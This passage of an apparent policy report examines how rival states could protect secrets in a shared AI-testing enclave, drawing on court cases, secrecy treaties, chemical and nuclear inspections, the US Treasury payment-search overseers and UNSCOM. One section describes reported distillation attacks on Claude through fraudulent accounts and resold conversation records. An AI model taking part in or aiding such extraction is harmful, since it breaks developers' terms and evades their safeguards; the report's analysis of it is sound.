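A state that gives up its immunity from being sued usually keeps its immunity from having its property seized. Embassies, warships and central bank reserves have especially strong protection. Property in commercial use, such as a state trading company's cargo, is easier to seize, but the company may be legally separate from the state and not responsible for its debts.

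A court judgment against a state can be hard to enforce. NML Capital, an investment fund, had won judgments in American courts over bonds that Argentina had stopped paying. In October 2012 it persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine naval training ship. Argentina had waived its immunity in the bonds, but that December an international tribunal ordered Ghana to release the ship because warships are immune.

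Argentina did pay the fund in 2016, after an American judge had barred it from paying its other bondholders unless it paid the fund too. That order worked because Argentina wanted to borrow again and needed banks in New York to handle its payments. The order gave the creditors leverage over a government whose property they had mostly failed to seize.

In the AI case, the United States would also want every copy of the answers destroyed, but no court officer could enter a Chinese military laboratory to check.

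### Why the International Court of Justice needs both states' consent

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, hears disputes between states, so a defendant there can't claim immunity. But it can hear a case only if both states consent. They can consent after the dispute arises, or beforehand in a treaty. A state can also file a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction over disputes with any other state that has done the same.

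Fewer than half of the UN's members have such a declaration in force. Britain has one, but the other four permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, China, Russia and France) do not. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it for supporting an armed rebellion. It also stopped taking part in the case, which it lost in 1986. The Security Council can act to enforce the Court's judgments, but when Nicaragua asked it to call for compliance, the United States vetoed the resolution, and China could veto a similar resolution against itself.

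The United States and China could give the Court jurisdiction over disputes in their testing agreement, but governments are reluctant to do this when military secrets are involved, because a state that sues over a leaked secret may have to reveal it to the judges. The American plan for joining the UN treaty on the law of the sea would keep disputes about military activities away from the treaty's tribunals. A fear of having to disclose military secrets was probably one reason, according to an analysis quoted in UNCLOS Debate's *Advice and consent resolution protects us from having to divulge military secrets*.

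### How the Court protected Timor-Leste's papers

A dispute between Timor-Leste and Australia shows what the Court can do when both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Timor-Leste, a small country north of Australia, had started an arbitration over a treaty on oil and gas, worth about $40 billion, in the sea between them. It argued that the treaty was invalid because Australia had spied on its cabinet during the negotiations, according to ILA Reporter's *Timor-Leste withdraws ICJ proceedings against Australia* (2015).

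On 3 December 2013, Australian intelligence agents searched the Canberra office of a lawyer who was advising Timor-Leste. They took papers and electronic files, including letters about the arbitration between the two countries, so Australia now held its opponent's legal advice.

Timor-Leste went to the Court two weeks later. Both states had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, Australia in 2002 and Timor-Leste in 2012. A state can carefully limit its consent, as Australia did by excluding disputes about sea boundaries in its declaration, but this case was about seized documents.

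#### The interim orders

Timor-Leste wanted the Court to take custody of the papers during the case. It also wanted a list of everyone who had learned their contents, and the destruction of all copies. Australia replied that it was enough protection that its Attorney-General had promised in writing that nobody involved in the arbitration or in negotiations over the Timor Sea would see the material.

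In *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2014), the International Court of Justice presumed that Australia would keep this promise in good faith. But the promise allowed officials to use the papers for national security, and information disclosed that way might spread further. The court also recognised that the harm from disclosing a secret might be impossible to undo.

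On 3 March 2014, exactly three months after the raid, the Court gave Australia three orders:

| Order | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| Ensure that nobody uses the material to Timor-Leste's disadvantage | 12 | 4 |
| Keep the material and any copies under seal | 12 | 4 |
| Do not interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers about the dispute | 15 | 1 |

The Court did not order Australia to hand over the papers or to list the people who had learned of their contents, as HSF Kramer's *ICJ orders provisional measures in proceedings between East Timor and Australia* (2014) points out.

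Britain, the United States and New Zealand are close intelligence partners of Australia, and the judges from all three voted against the first two orders, as did the judge Australia had chosen for the case. The judges may have thought the Attorney-General's promise was enough, but a state with few allies on the bench might hesitate to trust its secrets to such a vote.

#### How the case ended

In September 2014 the two governments asked for a pause to negotiate. In March 2015 Australia offered to return everything. A further order under the same title (International Court of Justice, 2015) authorised the return of the papers, still sealed and supervised by a representative of Timor-Leste. Australia gave them back on 12 May 2015, more than 17 months after the raid.

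Timor-Leste then dropped the case, so the Court never decided whether the raid was lawful. Timor-Leste treated the return as an implicit admission that Australia had violated its rights. Australia replied that the return showed its commitment to settling the dispute peacefully and that "[n]o other implication should be drawn", according to the International Court of Justice's *Case removed from the Court's List at the request of Timor-Leste* (2015).

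The interim orders seem to have worked, but the Court could not be sure. It relied on Australia's assurance that its intelligence agency had not inspected the documents. Timor-Leste said Australia had admitted that agents looked briefly at some of the papers during the search. A seal can show that nobody has opened a box since it was closed, but not whether someone photographed the contents first.

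The Court was also protecting an unusual kind of secret, a state's communications with its lawyers during a dispute with another state. It thought a state plausibly has a right to keep these confidential, because the two sides should be on an equal footing. An AI model's answers would not obviously qualify for the same protection.

It is less clear whether a state can override that right for reasons of national security, according to LSJ's *Timor Leste v Australia privilege security and international law*. *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* argues that an international tribunal should not concern itself with such reasons at all. Rival states would probably reject that view, since they guard these secrets for national security.

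Australia also had more reason to comply than a rival state would. It had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, it was still defending itself in the arbitration, and it would need to deal with its neighbour for decades.

### What friendly states write in their secrecy agreements

Friendly states often exchange classified information under published agreements that resemble data use agreements. The recipient must use the information only for the agreed purpose, protect it as carefully as its own secrets, and get permission before passing it to anyone else. But these agreements generally keep disputes out of court.

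| Agreement | How the parties settle disputes |
|---|---|
| Netherlands and Sweden, signed in 2024 | "exclusively through negotiation between the Parties" |
| United Kingdom and Portugal, signed in 2025 | By negotiation "through diplomatic channels" |
| United States and Ireland, signed in 2003 | No dispute clause |

The first clause, in Tractatenblad's *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands and the Kingdom of Sweden* (2024), rules out tribunals with the word "exclusively". The second, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protection of Classified Information* (2025), doesn't mention tribunals, but neither state could take the other to one under it. A cyber cooperation memorandum on the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of government policies, provides more explicitly that disputes under it "will not be referred to any national, international tribunal" or third party.

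The agreements also leave most of the investigating to the state that may have lost the information. Under the British agreement with Portugal, each state investigates incidents on its own territory. If it confirms that the other's information is lost or compromised, it must tell the other state as soon as practicable. The Dutch and Swedish authorities must report even suspected incidents immediately. Neither agreement provides for compensation.

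The American agreement with Ireland gives each state some chance to check how the other protects the information by letting security officials visit, according to the Irish Treaty Series' *Security Measures For The Protection Of Classified Military Information* (2006).

This works between friendly states because both governments want to catch leakers. If a Swedish official sold Dutch secrets, Sweden would have strong reasons to prosecute. The Dutch government would not need a court, because it could stop sharing. Either government can end the agreement with six months' notice, but it must keep protecting the information it has received for as long as that information stays classified. Between rivals, the government responsible for investigating a leak might have ordered it.

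The United States has been much more careful about what it shows a rival. Between 2007 and 2011, its Missile Defense Agency asked three times for permission to disclose classified information about missile tests to Russia, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Each permission covered only what Russian visitors could see and hear under controlled conditions. Russia sent visitors to two of the tests, and the agency never invited them to the third. They could report what they had seen but had no documents to copy. The US ban on selling bulk personal data to China reflects a similar reluctance to rely on a promise.

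### Is spying illegal, and how may a state retaliate?

International law has no general rule against spying in peacetime. Almost every country punishes foreign spies at home and sends its own abroad. Some lawyers infer that states have accepted the practice. Others think spying inside another country violates its sovereignty, at least when agents break into a building or damage a computer system. A third group thinks international law neither permits nor forbids it. Some treaties contain more specific rules, such as the one that protects embassies' papers.

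A signed testing agreement would partly avoid this debate. If the Chinese institute promised not to pass on the model's answers and then passed them on, China would have broken a binding agreement, whatever the general law on spying. But the agreement might not cover a separate intelligence agency that hacked an American server to get the same answers. The two states would have to forbid this expressly, and a government may be unwilling to limit its spies in writing. The states would also have to make the agreement legally binding, because many documents between governments, including some memoranda, are only political commitments.

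A state that has suffered a breach may take countermeasures, which means breaking one of its own obligations to the wrongdoer in order to make it comply. For example, the United States might suspend landing rights that it had promised to Chinese airlines. The UN's International Law Commission set out the main conditions in 2001, in its articles on state responsibility:

- The other state must actually have broken an obligation. If the United States were mistaken about the leak, its own response would be unlawful.
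- The aim must be to get the other state to stop or make amends. Punishment is not a permitted aim.
- The response must be proportionate to the injury, and the state should be able to reverse it as far as possible.
- The injured state must normally ask the other to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate first. It can act sooner if it urgently needs to protect its rights.
- It may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with the other state's diplomats and embassies.

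These conditions suit a continuing breach better than a leaked secret. If China were blocking an agreed inspection, it could end the countermeasures by letting the inspectors in. But if its scientists had already read a secret answer, China could not make them forget it, though the United States could still press for compensation.

The injured state also decides for itself whether a breach occurred. The enclave would record that the institute received the answers, but not what it did with them. China could deny the leak, call the American response unlawful, and take countermeasures of its own. With no judge to settle the question, each side could retaliate again while believing, or at least claiming, that it was in the right.

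A state can avoid some of these difficulties by responding with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats, cancelling a visit or refusing to run another test. It does not have to prove a breach first. But this option gives a large state far more power than a small one. Timor-Leste had little it could threaten to withhold from Australia, which may be one reason it went to court.

### American AI companies and the Chinese developers they accuse

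A private company has no sovereign immunity, but a contract can still be hard to enforce against it if it is based in a rival state. American AI companies have had this problem with distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but the American companies' terms of use forbid customers from using the answers to build a competing model.

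In February 2026, the American AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges, breaking its terms and its limits on where people may use the model.

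In June, Anthropic accused people linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). By September it was accusing seven Chinese developers, and it attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation (ClawBeat, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The rising totals give little sign that Anthropic's public complaints had deterred anyone, though they don't prove that distillation was growing, because Anthropic may also have become better at finding it.

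Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment at the time. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said the claims reflected American anxiety about losing technological dominance. He pointed out that distillation is common across the industry.

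Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate technique. It objects to the use of fake accounts and the breaking of terms, which Tian's point about common practice does not address. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in slowing its competitors, and the published figures don't establish how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI in general, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes.

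#### Why a lawsuit would be difficult

Anthropic has mainly responded publicly by disrupting the campaigns, publishing its findings and asking governments and other companies to act together. If it sued, it would face several of the problems that a data owner faces in any court. It would have to prove that a particular developer was behind accounts opened with false details and stolen credit cards, and then put a price on answers that it sells to ordinary customers for very little.

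An American judgment might be of some use against Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York and which does business in the United States. It would be much less useful against a developer with all its property in China, because a Chinese court would first have to agree to recognise it.

According to ClawBeat, some developers bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers. These developers may never have accepted Anthropic's terms, so Anthropic might have no contract claim against them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks direct extraction may be simple enough to stop but that this trade is much harder to prevent.

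#### How the two governments became involved

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency and other agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. The advisory can help companies recognise the methods, but it does not compensate them or bind anyone in China. According to Martindale, the Chinese government warned that it would take "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

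China helped remove UK Biobank's records from sale, but it has much less reason to help an American company act against some of China's leading AI developers.

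## How have states protected shared secrets without relying on courts?

Governments that distrust one another still let foreign inspectors into their chemical plants and nuclear sites, although they could rarely sue anyone if the inspectors leaked what they saw. To protect their secrets, they rely mainly on limiting what inspectors learn and on the threat of refusing further visits.

The table compares two inspection systems with two other arrangements: supervised searches of European payment records by American officials, and a deposit that secured American claims against Iran. The deposit did not protect secrets, but it is a rare case of a state leaving money out of its own reach to pay an opponent's claims.

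| Arrangement | What it protects | Who can stop misuse | Penalty | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Industrial and military secrets at inspected sites | The inspected state, by covering what inspectors don't need to see | Discipline for staff, and prosecution if the organisation lifts their immunity | States had never used its disputes commission by 2016, but staff have leaked documents |
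| Nuclear safeguards | What inspectors learn at nuclear sites | The inspection agency, or the inspected state by refusing access | Discipline for staff, and loss of access for the agency | Iran accuses the agency of leaks and keeps inspectors out of bombed sites |
| Terrorist Finance Tracking Programme | European payment records held by the US Treasury | Overseers who can block a search | The EU can suspend the agreement | Overseers blocked 167 searches in almost six years, and the Treasury twice kept data too long |
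| Algiers Accords | American claims against Iran | A neutral bank, which held the deposit | Iran loses money from the deposit | The deposit paid the private American claimants, but Iran stopped refilling it in 1992 |

### How chemical plants keep secrets from inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors check military sites and private factories. A factory that complies with the ban may still have trade secrets, such as an unpatented way of making a pesticide. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the inspections, and the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets out its duties of secrecy.

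The annex's rules are meant to keep most secrets from leaving the site. Inspectors may ask only for information they need, and may not record anything they learn by chance that is unrelated to chemical weapons. Their report must contain only facts relevant to compliance. Photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one site can stay locked up there.

The inspected state can also tell the inspectors which equipment, documents and areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to their visit. The convention's term for the negotiated limits on what inspectors see is "managed access". When another state has requested the inspection, the inspected state may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit the analysis of a sample to whether banned chemicals or their traces are present, so the inspectors can learn that a tank holds no nerve agent without learning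 what it does hold. It can also ask the inspectors to pick a few buildings to enter instead of searching them all, and because they choose which ones, it can't safely hide weapons in any of them.

The state must still demonstrate that it is complying, so if it covers a machine, it has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. Managed access resembles an enclave that releases only a model's score, because the other side gets an answer to its question but little else to misuse.

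#### What happens if an inspector leaks

Inspectors do leave with some secrets, so the annex also sets rules for staff. The OPCW must give a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state's activities. Each employee signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it, and the annex separately forbids them to disclose secrets even after the agreement ends.

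If a state alleges a leak, the OPCW's director-general must investigate promptly and discipline any employee found responsible. After a serious breach, the director-general may also lift the employee's legal immunity, which would let a national court try them. Ordinary law can therefore deter an individual inspector, but only if the organisation agrees to lift that immunity.

The OPCW itself is not liable for leaks by its staff. If an inspector sold a factory's process to a competitor, the OPCW would owe the factory nothing, however large the loss. This goes further than AWS's liability cap, which still lets a customer claim some compensation. One justification may be that member states fund the OPCW, so they would pay the compensation themselves.

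The annex provides a special commission for breaches that involve both a state and the organisation. According to OPCW (2016), it has 20 members who serve in a personal capacity, and nobody had called on it since its creation in 1997. In May 2024, its members practised conciliation and arbitration on an invented dispute (Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*). The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an independent body in The Hague, administers the commission. According to an early OPCW document, the commission had recommended this because using the OPCW's own staff could look like a conflict of interest in disputes involving the OPCW.

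The fact that the commission has gone unused is weak evidence that secrets are safe. States may not have noticed leaks, or may have thought a complaint would draw attention to the secret. Some staff have leaked information. In 2019, internal documents appeared online about the OPCW's investigation of an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The following year, the organisation reported that two former inspectors had broken their duty of confidentiality. The inspectors believed managers had suppressed evidence, and a secrecy agreement is unlikely to deter someone who leaks for a cause.

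Outsiders are a threat too. In 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers outside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. Russia belongs to the convention, so it was apparently seeking information that membership did not give it. The more a central organisation collects, the more attractive it becomes as a target, which is another reason to leave sensitive records at the inspected site.

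### Why Iran accuses nuclear inspectors of leaking

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting material to make them. Its standard agreement with these countries requires it to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information it learns. A leak can do more harm than one from a chemical factory, because the layout of a uranium plant could help someone sabotage or bomb it.

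Iran makes two accusations, and they need separating because the evidence for them differs so much.

**Confidential reports reach journalists.** On 13 November 2026, the agency circulated a confidential report on Iran to its member states, and two news agencies described it the same day. Two days later, Iran's foreign ministry blamed American and European pressure for repeated early leaks and called them a deliberate flaw in how the agency is run, according to *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. But any of the governments that received the report could have passed it to a reporter, so the leak doesn't show that the agency's own staff were responsible. The agency has no power to search a foreign ministry to find out who was.

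Iran has also treated such leaks as a legal matter. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak* reports that Iran's envoy in Vienna promised legal action over the leak of an earlier report and said Iran had been objecting and bringing proceedings for more than two decades. The leaks have continued despite any such proceedings.

In November 2026 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, accused the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, of passing information to Iran's enemies (Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026)). Iran had said in September that earlier breaches of confidentiality exposed information later used to sabotage inspected sites, according to *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026) from IRNA, the Iranian state news agency.

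This is much harder to check, because Israel and the United States have their own spies, satellites and informants, so an accurate attack on a site does not show that the IAEA supplied the details. In 2025 the agency accused Iran of having obtained and analysed confidential agency documents some years earlier, which Iran rejected. No court or neutral investigator has settled either accusation, and each side still makes decisions as if its own were true.

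#### What Iran did about access

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites for 12 days. Iran then passed a law suspending inspectors' access to declared sites, surveillance of equipment and data sharing until it received security guarantees, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras came down (Slavin, in *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA*).

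Iran still allowed some inspections. By early 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged nuclear site at least once since the bombing, except a power plant under construction, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. But Grossi told the agency's board in September that Iran had provided no information on its declared nuclear material and that inspectors had no access on site (Kamiar (2026), in *IAEA says Iran blocking nuclear inspectors as Hormuz threats mount*). In November the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let it inspect. Inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)).

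The threat of attack, more than leaks, seems to be why Iran hasn't resumed full inspections. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under that threat, and said it was committed to resuming full inspections once conditions allowed (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026)). But the accusations of leaks give Iran a further reason to refuse visits, because a government that expects to be bombed will worry more about who learns where its equipment is.

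Refusing access is a penalty that a state can impose immediately, without proving anything to a judge, but it is a crude one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires Iran to accept inspections, so other governments can treat its refusal as a breach in itself. They also can't tell whether Iran is protecting its sites from attack or hiding material. The refusal doesn't protect information the agency already has.

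### The overseers inside the US Treasury

The Terrorist Finance Tracking Programme is the closest of the four arrangements to a clean room. American analysts search records of international payments, many of them European, under rules that limit what they may look for. People from outside the Treasury watch the searches as they happen.

The programme began shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the Treasury started ordering Swift, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, to hand over data stored in the United States. Until the end of 2009, Swift kept identical copies of its data in Europe and the United States. It then began storing some data only in Europe, so the Treasury needed Europe's agreement. The European Parliament rejected the first version of the agreement and accepted a revised one in July 2010.

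A search now works roughly as follows, according to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022):

1. The Treasury asks for data, normally once a month. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks that the request is as narrow as possible, which takes about two days.
2. If Europol approves, Swift sends the data to the Treasury.
3. An analyst who wants to search the data must first enter the search's connection to terrorism. The system won't run a search without one.
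4. Overseers examine the search, either as it happens or afterwards. They can ask for more justification or block it.
5. The Treasury passes nothing on to other agencies until the overseers have finished.

Swift appoints three full-time overseers, and the European Commission appoints another. The four checked most searches as they happened and the rest within one working day.

#### How often the overseers intervened

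The European Commission's 2022 review covers three years, and its *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2019) covers the preceding 35 months.

| Period | Searches | Overseers asked for more information | Overseers blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to November 2018 | 39,020 | 645 | 53 | About 1 in 740 |
| December 2018 to November 2021 | 29,807 | 697 | 114 | About 1 in 260 |

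The overseers blocked these searches because the search terms were too broad. The rate nearly tripled between the two periods, and the reviews don't explain why. Analysts may have become less careful, or overseers stricter. A low rate could also mean either that analysts follow the rules or that overseers let too much through. But the 167 blocked searches do show that the overseers use their power, and a court could hardly have intervened within a day.

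The review teams tested the overseers' work by sampling searches themselves. In 2022 the EU team chose 20 at random and found no breaches. But if one search in ten had broken the rules, a sample of 20 would still have contained none about 12 per cent of the time. The team also couldn't see some details of those searches, because they concerned live investigations.

#### How far the EU depends on the Treasury

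The Treasury holds the data, runs the building and controls much of what outsiders learn about the programme. For part of the period from 2016 to 2018, the EU's overseer lacked some of the necessary security clearances, so only Swift's overseer could check searches as they happened. The EU's overseer reviewed the missed searches later, which helped to find mistakes but was too late to prevent them. Between rival states, a host that wanted less scrutiny could delay an overseer's clearances.

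Even with full clearance, the EU's overseer doesn't necessarily examine every search. The overseers can see which searches a colleague has chosen to review, and they generally skip those to avoid duplicate work. This makes sense when they trust one another, but two rival states would probably each want their own overseer to check every search.

The reviewers face similar limits. They signed agreements that exposed them to criminal or civil penalties for disclosing secrets, and the Treasury read their report before publication to identify anything classified. The Treasury also refuses to say how much data it receives, arguing that the figures could help terrorists work out which payments to avoid. EDRi, a digital rights group, reported that Peter Schaar, then Germany's data protection commissioner, complained after an earlier review that the report gave no idea of the extent of the transfers.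 EUobserver reported that a senior Commission official saw a conflict of interest in the review board.

The Treasury also twice broke the rule that it must delete data no search has extracted within five years. In May 2017, staff moved several batches to faster equipment and forgot to erase the originals, and nobody noticed until October 2018. The 2019 review accepted the Treasury's explanation that this could not happen again and called it a one-time incident. In September 2020, the Treasury found more old data, which staff had saved by accident while copying files in front of an auditor, and the 2022 review also called this a one-time incident.

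Analysts could not search the leftover data in either case, so the harm was probably small. But Swift's auditors monitored deletion closely, and one of them was watching the copying that caused the second mistake. If auditors can miss a forgotten copy under close supervision between allies, they would be very unlikely to find one that a rival had hidden.

A more serious doubt arose in 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the US National Security Agency had broken into Swift's systems directly. The overseers could not have seen this, because they watch only searches made through the agreed system. The European Parliament called for the EU to suspend the agreement. The Commission asked the American government about it, then said it had found no breach and kept the agreement in force.

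The EU had a practical reason to keep the agreement. It lets European police ask the Treasury to run searches, and they made 508 such requests in the three years covered by the 2022 review. Almost half of all leads from the searches went to Europol. Suspending the agreement would have punished the United States, but it would also have deprived European investigators of a tool they used in every terrorist incident that Europol worked on.

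### The deposit that Iran had to refill

Iranian revolutionaries seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979 and took its staff hostage. The United States froze Iranian assets, and American companies went to court over contracts that the new government had broken. The two governments settled the crisis in January 1981 through the Algiers Accords, which Algeria mediated. Iran released the hostages, the United States released most of the frozen assets, and a new tribunal in The Hague took over the claims.

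American claimants then needed assurance that Iran would pay if they won. The accords provided this through a security account, described in the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000). Of about $2 billion that had been held in American branches of American banks, $1 billion went into the account and the rest to Iran. A subsidiary of the Dutch central bank held the deposit, and Algeria's central bank acted as the neutral agent. The tribunal's awards to American claimants were paid directly from the account. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to promptly restore it to at least that level, until the tribunal's president certified that every award against Iran had been paid.

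For a decade this worked well. The balance often fell below the minimum after a large award, and Iran topped it up. The tribunal had made this easier by letting Iran use the deposit's interest, which the bank kept in a separate account.

On 5 November 1992, several large awards reduced the balance to about $253.6 million. The bank notified Iran the same day, but Iran did not make up the $246 million shortfall.

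#### Why nobody could make Iran pay

The United States brought a claim before the tribunal in September 1993 and waited more than seven years for a decision. Iran argued that the account existed only to pay awards and already held more than enough. It estimated that the two private claims still pending were worth at most $62 million before interest. It also pointed out that the United States had never had to make a similar deposit for claims Iran might win. Iran promised to add money if the balance became too small.

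The tribunal disagreed because the accords set a fixed minimum. The two governments could have agreed on a minimum that shrank as claims were settled, but they had not. In December 2000 the tribunal ruled that Iran had been in breach since 1992. But it declined to order Iran to pay, saying it expected Iran to comply now that the obligation was clear.

Iran still did not pay, so the United States returned to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. In *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the judges admitted that Iran had not refilled the account as they had expected. This time they formally requested that it do so, but added that they had no power to enforce their decisions.

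The United States had also suggested two ways to press Iran without enforcement. It could pay whatever it owed Iran into the account until the balance recovered, or the tribunal could stop hearing Iran's claims until Iran complied. The tribunal refused both. It thought its job was to decide the cases before it, so it could not hold back one side's cases as a penalty. But the two governments had agreed to something like the first idea in a 1996 settlement, when the United States paid part of the money it owed Iran into the account.

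The claimants seem to have lost nothing from the refusal to refill. Iran told the tribunal in 2003 that no private American claim was left unpaid. The governments had settled thousands of smaller claims for a lump sum in 1990, so those claims did not need individual rulings from the tribunal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Completed Programs*, American officials then examined 3,066 claims, granted 1,066, and paid those awards in full, plus about a third of the interest.

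The protection therefore came mainly from the money already in the account, while the promise to add more failed once Iran decided that doing so was unnecessary. A deposit meant to deter leaks would have to be large enough from the beginning, and it would be harder to obtain. Iran left $1 billion in the account because the United States already controlled the money and Iran wanted the rest of it back. Neither the United States nor China holds frozen assets of the other's on anything like that scale to bargain with.

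#### A claim about military secrets

Before the revolution, the United States sold Iran advanced weapons and gave it classified information about them. In one of its claims before the tribunal, the United States argued in 1982 that Iran had broken a contractual duty to keep this material secure, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* recounts.

In 2004, the tribunal was still ruling on preliminary objections to that claim. It had already paid out on ordinary debts, such as unpaid bills, where a claimant could produce an invoice. But after more than two decades it had not decided whether Iran had let a secret leak, let alone what the secret was worth. A deposit makes it easier to collect an award, but someone still has to decide that a breach occurred.

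### When UN inspectors in Iraq became a cover for spying

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council created a commission called UNSCOM to find and destroy its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had few staff of its own and borrowed most of its experts from governments, which kept paying them. It also depended on governments for intelligence, including photographs from American spy planes.

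Iraq hid equipment and documents from the inspectors, so in the mid-1990s UNSCOM began intercepting Iraqi radio messages to learn what Iraq was moving before a visit. American, British and Israeli intelligence services helped. This was spying of a sort, but it served the commission's own task.

In January 1999, American officials told newspapers that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. That March, the *Washington Post* reported that, without UNSCOM's knowledge, American intelligence had also hidden listening equipment in the system the inspectors used to send video from their monitoring cameras. The equipment picked up Iraqi military communications that had little to do with banned weapons.

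The American government said publicly that its help was meant to uncover hidden weapons, and denied using the inspectors to undermine Saddam Hussein's government. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, denied approving spying by any member state. His denial and the newspaper's account could both be true, since the listening equipment would have worked without UNSCOM's knowledge. Outsiders still don't know exactly how much of the information served purposes other than disarmament.

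For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, and by late 1998 it had largely stopped cooperating. UNSCOM withdrew its staff that December, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing, and Iraq did not let the inspectors back in. The newspaper reports came a few weeks later, too late to have caused the break, but they made it much harder to argue that UNSCOM should return.

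A year later, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return. Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002, so for nearly four years other countries had to guess what weapons it had. After the 2003 invasion, American-led search teams found no stockpiles.

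The United States paid no compensation and faced no formal penalty, and it could have vetoed any that the Security Council proposed. The main harm, the loss of the inspections, also affected governments that had done nothing wrong.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can reject an inspector in advance and examine the team's equipment when it arrives. Iraq, which had accepted inspections after a military defeat, had no such control over who came or what they brought. Checks like these might not have found a well-hidden device, but they would have made it riskier to plant one.

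### What did the work of a court

A court can order someone to stop misusing a secret. In the payments programme, the overseers stop misuse before the results leave the building, and they don't need to prove that harm is imminent, as an owner seeking an injunction must. Managed access works earlier still, because the host can keep a secret from the inspectors so that they can't leak it. Both depend on having a representative of the secret's owner in the room when the other side looks at it.

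The neutral bank paid awards from the security account, so claimants did not have to look for Iranian property to seize. But the account worked alongside a tribunal and could not have replaced one.

States punished violations mostly by withdrawing cooperation. Iran could shut out inspectors, and the EU could stop the flow of payment data. The threat is strongest when the other side would lose something it values and the side making the threat would lose little. After the Snowden leaks, the EU's position was weaker than it formally appeared because its own police relied on the programme.

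None of the four arrangements had a good substitute for a court's power to demand evidence. The listening equipment in Iraq became public because officials talked to reporters, and Iran's accusations against the IAEA remain unproved. An overseer could stop a Chinese institute from copying an American model's answers out of an enclave. But if the institute were allowed to take the answers away, none of these arrangements would show the United States whether a military laboratory had read them.

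## What could replace legal enforcement in an enclave shared by rival states?

Rival states that test each other's AI models can't rely on a court, but either can refuse to take part in the next test. The threat of refusal protects a secret only if the other side wants further tests badly enough and thinks it might be caught.

### Agreements that need no judge

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each side keeps because it would lose more than it would gain by breaking the agreement. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) describes how each party decides for itself whether to continue, and stops if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing. Nobody outside the relationship decides whether a violation occurred, assesses damages or imposes a penalty.

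Suppose American and Chinese institutes test each other's models every six months, and the Americans believe the Chinese institute leaked some answers. They can cancel the next test without convincing a judge. If China expects this and values the later tests more than the answers, it has a reason not to leak the answers.

Telser applied the theory to buyers and sellers. In *The Limits of Leviathan*, Scott and Stephan (2006) compare treaties with contracts and argue that many of each are enforced mostly by repeat dealings, reputation and a preference for reciprocity. In the chapter *Lessons from Contract Theory*, they say the difficulty is that states gain by cooperating, but a state can gain even more by cheating while the others cooperate.

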